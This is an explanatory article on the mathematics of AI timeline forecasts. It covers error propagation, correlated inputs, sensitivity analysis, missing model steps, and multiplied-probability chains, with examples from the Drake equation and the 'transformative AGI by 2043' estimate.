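# How AI timeline forecasts respond to missing steps and wide input uncertainty

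## How a chain of uncertain estimates becomes a date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will first reach a stated level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or matching human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Forecasters usually give a range of dates with probabilities because they are unsure about almost every input. Some forecasts come from asking experts, but the answers depend on the question. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents one of the leading forecasts, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Other forecasts extrapolate from measured trends in AI companies' revenue, the computation used to train AI models, or the models' scores on tests of ability.

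Most of the extrapolations have the same form. The forecaster estimates how much of some quantity the milestone requires, how much exists today and how fast the quantity grows. These quantities have grown by a roughly constant factor each year, so their growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster can therefore measure the gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and divide it by the orders of magnitude gained per year to get the number of years remaining.

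### Distance over speed

Let R be the amount that the milestone requires, A the amount available now, and g the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. After t years the available amount is A × 10^(gt). Setting that equal to R and solving for t gives the number of years to wait:

$$T = \frac{\log_{10} R - \log_{10} A}{g}$$

Revenue is a quick test case. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and that figure was growing about 4.1-fold a year. To reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, it would have to grow 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. Growth of 4.1-fold a year is 0.61 orders of magnitude a year, so at that rate it would take about 6 years. It would therefore reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031, the same date that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives for this extrapolation.

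Forecasts of AI ability more often use computation. A developer can improve a model by using more computation to train it, or by finding better algorithms and data that get more out of the same computation. Forecasters combine the two as effective compute, which Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), defines as training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of its parts.

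The *Direct Approach interactive model* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is one of the simplest examples. It multiplies three projections: the money spent on the largest training run, the computation a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. Transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, counts as achievable in the first year when the product exceeds the requirement. Other forecasts differ mainly in where the requirement comes from. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report took it from the human brain, and the AI Futures forecast takes it from the trend in time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate).

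Some work on other questions also converts orders of magnitude to years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has automated AI research. It restates this as 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, because effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year.

A hypothetical example shows how an error in an input changes the formula's result. Suppose a milestone needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than any developer has today. Effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, with half of that growth from more computation and half from better algorithms. The milestone is then 20 years away. If growth were 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, it would be 10 years away.

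### Errors in the requirement

The derivative of the formula with respect to the logarithm of the requirement is 1/g. If growth is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a forecaster who puts the requirement ten times too low gets a date two years too early. At 1.0 orders a year, the date is one year too early. Underestimating the amount available now by the same factor makes the date too late by the same number of years. Because growth is exponential, large errors in the requirement shift the date by only a few years, which is why a forecaster can be unsure of the requirement by a factor of a thousand and still offer a date.

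The requirement is usually a product of several guesses. In Epoch AI's model, one of them is how many tokens (word fragments) a judge must read before telling a model's writing from an expert's, and the 80% interval for that number runs from 2,000 to 222,000. For the invented milestone, suppose that the requirement is the product of five factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about three in either direction. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, and when independent quantities add, so do their variances:

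$$\sigma = \sqrt{5 \times 0.5^2} \approx 1.12 \text{ orders of magnitude}$$

The five factors have a combined standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude, or 2.2 years at two years per order. This is much less than five times the individual standard deviation of 0.5 orders, because some factors will be too high while others are too low. Stacking worst cases therefore badly exaggerates the uncertainty. A cautious forecaster who uses the 90th percentile value for all five factors gets a requirement 3.2 orders above the central one and a date 6.4 years later. If the factors are independent and normally distributed on the log scale, the chance of a requirement that high is about 0.2%.

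When one factor is much more uncertain than the others, it accounts for most of the total uncertainty. If one of the five factors had a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude instead of 0.5, the total's standard deviation would be 2.24 orders, and knowing the other four factors exactly would only reduce it to 2.

All of this depends on independence. If the five factors are fully correlated, so that one being too low means all are too low, nothing cancels. The standard deviations themselves then add, to 2.5 orders of magnitude or 5 years. For n factors with the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of the sum is

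$$\sigma^2 = n s^2 \left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

In the example, a correlation of 0.25 raises the spread from 2.2 to 3.2 years, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 3.9 years.

Correlation of this kind is easy to overlook because it often comes from the forecasters rather than the subject matter. Epoch AI took several inputs from polls of its own staff, including the ceiling on algorithmic progress, the gains from specialised chips, and how well progress in computer vision carries over to other AI. The published simulation draws each of these separately. If the staff were too optimistic about AI in general, all these inputs would be off in the same direction, and the simulated range would be too narrow.

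Risk assessors in other fields have met the same problem. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, warns that dependencies between sources of uncertainty can greatly affect the overall uncertainty. One remedy, which a timeline forecaster could apply in an afternoon, is to try a range of correlations. In *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides*, experts found it hard to judge how strongly their errors about exposure and toxicity were correlated, so they reran the simulation at eight rank correlations between −1 and 1.

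### Errors in the growth rate

The derivative of T with respect to g is −T/g. In the invented example, that is −40 years per unit of growth rate, so each extra 0.1 orders a year makes the date about four years earlier. This effect grows with the gap, unlike the effect of the requirement. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, the same 0.1 would move the date by less than a year. For a distant milestone, the growth rate matters most. If true growth is 0.42 orders a year instead of 0.5, the date in the example moves 3.8 years later, nearly the same as the four-year delay if the requirement had been 100 times too low.

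The derivative is accurate only for small changes. For larger ones, slower growth delays the date by more than faster growth brings it forward. Raising growth from 0.5 to 0.6 brings the date forward by 3.3 years, while lowering it to 0.4 delays it by 5. Doubling growth brings the date forward by 10 years, and halving it delays the date by 20. This asymmetry produces a long late tail even when uncertainty about the growth rate is symmetrical. If g has a bell-shaped distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the central date is still 20 years away, but the 95% range runs from about 13 years to about 48, which is 7 years before the centre to 28 years after it. As g approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

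Real estimates of growth are less certain than that. After reviewing the evidence on AI software, Ho, of Epoch AI, estimated that efficiency grows tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. That is 1.0 order of magnitude per year, with a range from 0.3 to 1.7. If better software alone had to close the gap of ten orders of magnitude, the central estimate of the wait would be 10 years, with an interval from 6 to 33 years. The error bars on the estimates that Ho collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year, which would mean waits from 242 years down to 4 years.

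With default settings, Epoch AI's model gives a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084, so the late side of the distribution spans 55 years and the early side only four. Slow growth rates contribute to this skew, as do the model's ceilings on algorithmic progress and on the share of world output that anyone would spend on a training run. Epoch AI cautions that models of this type can overstate the chance of especially long timelines because they project past trends forward without modelling the economic decisions behind them.

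### Steps that the model lacks

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a quantity in the model, such as the requirement or the growth rate. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps the model should include and how they should connect. The most difficult case is an unmodelled step, which is a stage, requirement or feedback that affects the date but is missing from the calculation. How much the omission distorts the estimated date depends on how the missing step connects to the others.

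| What the forecaster left out | Wait at 0.5 orders a year | Wait at 1.0 orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years | 10 years |
| An extra requirement: 100 times more effective compute | 24 years | 12 years |
| An extra stage in series: three years of work that cannot start until the compute exists | 23 years | 13 years |
| A feedback that doubles the growth rate once half the gap has closed | 15 years | 7.5 years |
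| A gate with a one-in-five chance of never opening | 20 years, or never | 10 years, or never |

An extra requirement widens the gap that growth has to close. Each order of magnitude it adds delays the date by 1/g years, where g is growth in orders of magnitude per year, so faster growth shortens the delay. An extra stage in series, such as testing or building a factory, adds its full duration to the wait however fast growth is. The sooner everything else finishes, the larger that stage's share of the total wait.

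A stage that runs in parallel affects the finish date only if it finishes last. Suppose developers also need power stations that take 12 years to build, and construction starts today. This would push a 10-year forecast back to 12 years but leave a 20-year forecast unchanged. When durations are uncertain, adding parallel tracks also makes the average finish later. If two independent tracks each take 20 years, give or take 2.2, the later one finishes after 21.3 years on average, even though each track's own average is still 20. With ten such tracks, the last finishes after 23.4 years on average.

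A feedback changes the growth rate along the way, so a single division no longer gives the answer. The forecaster has to add up the time spent on each stretch of the gap:

$$T = \int_0^{G} \frac{dx}{g(x)}$$

Here G is the whole gap in orders of magnitude, and g(x) is the growth rate after x orders of magnitude have closed. The feedback that forecasters discuss most is AI speeding up AI research, which can make growth superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Because of this feedback, Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds replaced the division with an economic growth model. Feedback can also slow growth. Halving the growth rate at the midpoint of the example would lengthen the wait by ten years, to 30, whereas doubling it shortens the wait by only five.

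A gate is a condition that may never be met, such as the discovery of a necessary idea or the repeal of a law. It barely changes the middle of a forecast. If the 20-year date with its spread of 2.2 years is given a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives, the median moves by only about eight months, to 20.7 years. But the forecast no longer has a 90th percentile, because the total probability of arrival is only 80%, and the average wait becomes infinite. Epoch AI's ceilings work somewhat like gates. Transformative AI arrives by 2100 in 91% of the simulated runs. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled its charts to cover only arrivals within the century, which left out the other 9%.

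A model can also contain every relevant quantity and connect them wrongly. Adding the growth of computation to the growth of algorithmic efficiency treats the two as separate, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that efficiency gains depend on how much computation a developer uses. Its experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 training operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Two such scale-dependent changes account for 88% (measured on a log scale) of the efficiency gains that the paper reconstructs at 2023 levels of computation. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, while the reconstruction extends to 10^23. Ho finds the result suggestive but calls that extrapolation heroic, and it does rely heavily on small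 models.

The difference matters as soon as someone asks what a slowdown in computing would do. In the invented example, computation and algorithms each contribute 0.25 orders a year. If the growth of computation halves and algorithms carry on regardless, the total falls to 0.375 and the wait becomes 27 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress itself depends on computation, and there halving the growth of computation halves the growth of time horizons. The same proportionality in the example would cut growth to 0.25 and make the wait 40 years. The inputs are the same in both cases, and 13 years hang on how they connect. (The paper's result rests on an assumption that it describes as contestable, one that rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone.)

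### What simulation and sensitivity analysis can find

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. Modellers often confuse the two.

Monte Carlo simulation is the usual tool for uncertainty analysis. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, draws one value from each, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the milestone arrives by 2040 is the model's probability for 2040. Simulation can handle lopsided distributions, ceilings and feedbacks that a formula could not. It does not add correlations that the forecaster left out, and on its own it does not show which input produced the spread. Saltelli and colleagues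 note that a simulation done honestly may give an inconveniently wide range, which can lead modellers to narrow the inputs until the output looks acceptable.

The simplest sensitivity analysis moves one input at a time to the low and high ends of its range, holds the others at their central values, and records how far the result moves. In the example, raising the growth rate from 0.25 to 1.0 changes the wait from 40 years to 10, while moving the requirement one standard deviation either way changes it only to 18 or 22 years. The method correctly ranks the growth rate as the input with the larger effect, and it is easy to follow.

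This procedure omits the effects of changing several inputs together. If the requirement is 100 times higher and growth is 0.25, the wait is 48 years, but adding the two separate effects to the central estimate gives only 44. The unexplored share of combinations grows with the number of inputs. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, one-at-a-time changes leave more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. The method is adequate only for linear models. The gap-and-growth formula is linear in the logarithms of the requirement's factors when the growth rate is fixed, but it is not linear in the growth rate. The method is still common. In a review of 280 highly cited papers, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the sensitivity analyses they classified changed one input at a time.

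Variance-based sensitivity analysis moves all the inputs together and divides the variance of the results among them. It uses two measures, both named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, give their general form, and for a single input X_i and a forecast date T they are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[T \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

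where X_~i stands for all the inputs except X_i. The first-order index, S_i, is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of X_i. The total index, S_Ti, is the fraction that would remain if the analyst learned everything except X_i. A total index larger than the first-order one means that the input interacts with others, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains.

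These indices can be worked out by hand for the invented forecast. Suppose the growth rate is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and the gap has a mean of ten orders of magnitude and the standard deviation of 1.12 from the five independent factors. The first-order index is then 0.95 for the growth rate and 0.04 for the gap, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.01. The total indices, which include the interaction, are 0.96 and 0.05. A forecaster with a month for research should clearly spend it on the growth rate.

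When inputs are correlated, the indices can't be read as shares of the variance, and in one of Portone and colleagues' examples a total index exceeds 1. Variance also summarises a long tail poorly, and it has no finite value when the model includes a gate. The forecaster then has to analyse something bounded, such as the probability of arrival by 2040, or use methods that compare whole distributions.

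None of these techniques can detect a step that the model lacks. In the example, the shares sum to 1 because they are shares of the variance that the model produces, which a missing step doesn't contribute to. Running more simulations only makes the estimates from the same model more precise. *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* (2016) states that without an explicit term for the difference between model and reality, the results hold only "given the model is a perfect representation of reality" for some values of its inputs.

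Observations can expose a structural error, but not reliably. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) describes the sign of such an error as a mismatch with the data that no parameter values can remove. It also describes how fitting can hide this sign by shifting the parameters to wrong values that compensate for the error.

Portone and colleagues demonstrate this in a toy problem. They generated 100 noisy points between x = 0 and x = 2 from a gentle curve, 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³), and fitted a straight line. The fit gave wrong values for both the intercept and the slope, with little uncertainty, and its 95% intervals failed to cover the data. The error grows beyond the data. A least-squares line through that curve reaches about 7 at x = 4, where the true value is 13, and the line's error bars give no sign of the gap. A timeline forecast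 always extrapolates beyond its data in this way, because it extends past trends to a level of ability that no AI has reached.

A forecaster who suspects that a particular step is missing can add it as another uncertain input. Portone and colleagues did something similar when they added a term of uncertain size and shape to their straight line, and the intervals then covered the data. Suppose that the invented milestone may need extra effective compute, anywhere from zero to four orders of magnitude, with all values equally likely. Adding this input moves the average wait from 23 years to 28. Its first-order index is only 0.03, because the index measures how much an input spreads the dates, not how far it shifts them all. Dropping the input because of its low index would therefore shorten the average wait by nearly five years.

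People keep proposing terms that the models lack. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists data shortages and the automation of chip research among its model's omissions. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion lack a parameter for how well millions of virtual researchers could divide up their work and combine the results. Once somebody has thought of such a term, modelers can give it a range and add it to the simulation. But Benford and colleagues say flatly that an uncertainty analysis cannot include steps that nobody has thought of.

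## Chains of multiplied guesses, from the Drake equation to AGI by 2043 (1961–2023)

People were multiplying uncertain guesses long before anyone forecast AI that way. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that humans could detect, as a product of seven factors:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

R_* is the rate at which stars form, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, f_i is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Astronomers know the rate of star formation to within about a factor of ten. Nobody knows how readily life starts, because Earth is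 the only known case.

Most users of the equation have nevertheless entered a single best guess for each factor. Many got an N in the hundreds or far higher, which makes it odd that nobody has detected another civilization. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

### What single guesses hide

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each factor. It begins with a toy example in which the chance of intelligent life arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best single guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none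 is e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10^(−44).

A Monte Carlo simulation that draws each factor at random from its range, instead of using a point estimate, produces an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time. The point estimates understated that chance by more than 42 orders of magnitude, even though each was a fair summary of its factor.

Both calculations agree on the average. The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so the expected number of civilisations is 100 either way. But a few very high draws account for most of that average. Each factor can be at most twice its central value, while it can easily be ten times below it. On a logarithmic scale each has a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude, which makes 1.3 orders for all nine together. The median draw implies only about nine civilisations, and fewer than one draw in five implies more than 100. In about a quarter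 of the draws the expected number is below one, and then the galaxy is usually empty. In symbols, if N is the expected number of civilisations given the factors, the chance of an empty galaxy is the average of e^(−N) over all the draws, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-N}\right] \gg e^{-\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

The left side averages over the uncertainty first, and the low draws dominate the result. The right side uses the average N, so the low draws have little effect on it.

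For the real equation, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected dozens of published estimates of N, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million, with 64% above 100. They then repeatedly picked one published value at random for each of the seven factors and multiplied them. The resulting synthetic estimates have a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but a 30% chance that N is below one. Resampling the literature gives an interval of 27% to 52% for that chance, so outliers do not explain all of it. The chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe is 10%, with an interval of 0.2% to 20%.

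With distributions that Sandberg and colleagues chose themselves, the chance that N is below one rises to 52%, even though the mean is still 27 million. This result depends heavily on their decision to let the rate at which life starts vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, around a generous median of one start per habitable planet. Even if every other factor takes its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about that rate gives a 41% chance of N below one. A biologist who thinks 50 orders is far too many could fairly reject the 52%. The 30% figure is more robust because it uses only other people's published estimates, though it inherits any bias they share. Its calculation also samples each factor separately, although an author who is optimistic about life may well be optimistic about intelligence too.

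How much of this applies to AI timelines depends on the question. A spread of 1.3 orders of magnitude in the requirement would move the previous section's hypothetical milestone by only 2.6 years. But Drake's question has a threshold, since there is either at least one other civilization or none. Whether AI will reach the milestone by 2043 also has a threshold, and a forecaster who answers from central estimates alone can be badly overconfident in either direction.

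### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even with honest distributions for every input, a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put that assumption into the arithmetic. Let s be the probability that the argument is sound, p the probability of the event if it is sound, and q the probability of the event if it is flawed. The overall probability is then

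$$P(\text{event}) = s\,p + (1 - s)\,q$$

A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a thousand if it did. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the reader's overall probability, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The reader's probability should therefore be about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

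The true rate of flawed arguments may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction. Audits of working spreadsheets have found error rates of around 88%. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. One analysis used about 30 steps to conclude that the probability of a particle collider destroying the Earth by making an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step has only one chance in 10,000 of an error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the probability it was meant to establish. The argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had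 been running for five years. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, which any living observer would see whether or not such disasters were common.

In two of the historical cases in *Probing the Improbable*, the error came from an unmodelled step, and better measurements of the inputs would not have corrected it. American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model neglected lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, roughly a hundredth of its real age. He left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

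Correcting for possible errors in the argument usually raises a tiny calculated probability, because nearly any fallback value is higher, and lowers one close to 1. It hardly changes probabilities in the middle. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 10% estimate that becomes 10.001%. For an AI forecast, a slight suspicion of error should therefore barely change a 50% chance by a given year, but it should make a reader very wary of a 1% or 99% chance.

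The quantity q is hard to estimate because, by definition, the reader has no argument left to derive it from. For a collider, nobody has much idea what value to use. Timelines are easier, because a reader who abandons one model can fall back on surveys, trend extrapolations or other people's models. A second argument also helps if it is independent of the first, because both must fail before the reader is left with the fallback. Two models that use the same growth rate are not independent in this way.

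### Chains of probabilities

Drake's factors include quantities, such as the number of habitable planets, that can be larger than one. A different kind of chain multiplies only probabilities. The forecaster lists the things that must happen before the milestone, estimates the chance of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

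No probability can exceed 1, so adding a step can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 70% each give 2.8%.

When a forecaster multiplies quantities, independent errors partly cancel, but a reluctance to give high probabilities makes the estimate for every step too low, and these errors compound. If each of ten steps has a true chance of 95%, the whole chain has about a 60% chance of coming true. A forecaster who says 85% for each step gets about 20%.

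Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, named this problem in 2016 in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or 1.6% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%. Trump won it.

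Yudkowsky blames three errors. The first is to multiply absolute probabilities where the formula calls for conditional ones. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the favourable kind, each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, and in the unfavourable kind each has a 10% chance. At the outset, each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four gives 6%. The correct probability that all four succeed is 33%, because success at the first step is strong evidence of being in the favourable world. Given that success, the second step has an 82% chance, and the later steps have close to a 90% chance if the earlier ones succeed. Silver seems to have made this error in his forecast, since a candidate who has got through four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster had supposed.

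The second error is to treat a step as necessary when it can be bypassed. If a step has a 50% chance and an independent alternative also has 50%, the chance of getting past that point is 75%. The third error is reluctance to give probabilities near 1. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, adds that people who have read the research on overconfidence are especially prone to this reluctance. In late March 2016, the market price of about 75% must have meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, followed by a 90% chance at the convention. Either figure would have sounded rash to a reader who knows how often people's 90% predictions fail.

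Yudkowsky advised avoiding this style of reasoning altogether, which goes further than the three errors justify. The formula is a theorem, so it gives the right answer whenever the inputs are right, and all three errors involve wrong inputs or a wrong list of steps. Yudkowsky's other example had been Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) would work. Kaufman replied within days in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He pointed out that people had produced few cases, though the discussion had turned up a handful more, including some from forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. He wanted to see more examples before concluding that the method gives worse estimates than whatever people would use instead.

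That still seems the right comparison to ask for, but nobody in the exchange supplied it. Silver's forecast is a single outcome, and most forecasters of a distant technology have no tool as good as a prediction market. The opposite method, listing separate ways an event could happen, can overestimate its probability. Someone who lists ten independent ways and gives each a 5% chance, because they are reluctant to go lower, will conclude that the event has a 40% chance. If each chance was really 1%, the answer should have been just under 10%.

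Both sides' arguments support some fairly modest practical advice. Before estimating a late step, a forecaster should imagine that all the earlier steps have come true and ask what else would probably be true in that world. For each step, it also helps to ask whether the milestone could arrive without it.

### Transformative AGI by 2043

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, applied the method to AI at length for an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI. They knew the objections to the method. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They called this transformative AGI, which they explicitly described as a much higher bar than AI that is brilliant but expensive or only at some things.

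Their ten steps appear below. The right-hand column recalculates each step's probability with doubled odds, so 60% (odds of 3 to 2) becomes 75% (3 to 1).

| What must happen by 2043 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 75% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 57% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 28% |
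| Industry produces cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 75% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 63% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 82% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 95% |
| War does not | 70% | 82% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 97% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **3.3%** |

The last five rows give the chance that nothing in that category delays the milestone past 2043, so they allow for wars and depressions that do less damage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe depression over the 20 years at about 10%, but the chance of one causing such a delay at only 5%. The result also depends heavily on the deadline, as they gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100.

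"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" argues that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high inputs, and that even 3% is unlikely. Yet doubling the odds of every step gives 3.3% without making any single input look extreme. The estimate for the algorithms, for example, rises from 60% to 75%, which should not seem outlandish to someone who finds 60% plausible.

Correlation between steps raises the figure again. If the first five steps depend on a common cause, such as the overall pace of technology, their probabilities rise and fall together. This example assumes that a fast or slow pace is equally likely and keeps the averages in the right-hand column. Each of the five probabilities is higher when the pace is fast, and lower when it is slow, by half the distance from its average to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The algorithms step, for example, has an 87.5% chance at a fast pace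 and 62.5% at a slow one. The chance of all ten steps is then 6.3%, about 16 times the published figure.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would object that their estimates were already conditional, so adding correlation counts it twice. They did raise some numbers for this reason. For example, their figure for chip and power production is much higher than it would have been for a world with no AGI in prospect. The objection is sound if they fully imagined worlds where the earlier steps had succeeded, but several commenters doubted that they had. One noted that the 70% for war depends on Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking, although the step before it assumes that chip production has expanded enormously, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders conceded that their figure may have relied too heavily on where factories are today.

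#### Requirements that can stand in for one another

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the essay's structure was wrong and that better conditional probabilities could not fix it. Algorithms, running costs and chip supply are partly substitutes, so abundant chips can make up for poor algorithms. Christiano compared the essay's method to calculating a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its average, on the mistaken assumption that each of the five has to be above its own average, when the real chance is one half.

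Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. That does not meet the point, since if the five quantities are independent, the conditional probabilities are one half as well. The 1 in 32 is a correct answer to a question about all five that nobody needed to ask. Forecasts based on effective compute avoid the problem, because a surplus of computation can cover a deficit in algorithms, or the reverse. (Christiano withdrew part of the criticism after noticing that the running-cost step did allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain. That left it unclear what the separate step for algorithms was measuring.)

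Christiano also thought that automating research and development would radically shorten the path to AGI, and called this the bigger disagreement. This effect is a feedback, in the sense used earlier, and a list of ten hurdles can include it only indirectly, by raising the probability of clearing the hurdles that faster research would help with. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer said they had done this. They expected the acceleration to be moderate until AI was already close to the transformative level.

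Another commenter noticed that the list included five surprises that would slow AI down and none that would speed it up. The commenter proposed three that would speed it up: an international race, scientific breakthroughs from an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world on track when it otherwise would not be, the total rises from 0.4% to 14%. At 1% each, it is still over 3%. Sanders agreed that they had given no explicit probability to such cases and that including them was very reasonable. The omission therefore affected the total more than doubling the odds of every step did. The 14% is no better established than the 0.4%, because the 5% figures were invented for illustration.

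Loosening the definition of AGI has a similar effect. If the definition no longer requires low running costs and cheap robots, on the grounds that expensive AGI without a body could still transform or endanger the world, the product rises to 4%. If it also no longer requires growth in chips and power, the product rises to 9%.

The flawed-argument formula matters especially here because the essay's calculated probability, 0.4%, is so low. Suppose a reader gives the essay a 90% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put transformative AGI by 2043 at 20%. The reader's overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.4%, six times the essay's figure. Even a 2% chance of a serious flaw would roughly double the essay's figure. A fallback of 20% is not excessive, since the 2023 survey of AI academics had a median of 2047 under one of its two definitions.

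#### What later evidence bears on

No event could have settled the forecast by the end of 2026, 17 years before its deadline, but several of the steps can be checked against evidence. The third step has the lowest probability, 16%, and so the most room to rise. It required software and hardware together to become at least five orders of magnitude more cost-efficient than they were at the time, or than the human brain. At Anson Ho's central estimate, software efficiency grows tenfold each year, which would produce five orders of magnitude in five years. At the bottom of Ho's 80% interval, it doubles each year, which would take 17 years from 2023 and still meet the deadline. However, Ho measured the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and the cost of running an AGI may not fall as quickly. The comparison suggests that 16% is low but doesn't provide a better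 estimate.

Progress in automated coding and research since 2023 is directly relevant to the first step. If AI speeds up research in general, that progress is also relevant to the next four, and this would cause the correlation between the steps. It is much less relevant to whether robots will be cheap.

The essay's estimate for the second step, learning faster than humans, drew on the example of self-driving cars, which had taken far longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. Sanders said in advance what would change this view. Robotaxis that still struggled with crowded car parks in 2030 would count against AGI, while wide deployment across the United States by then would be roughly what Sanders expected. Cars that quickly learned the signs and rules of new countries would be a strong reason to raise the estimate.

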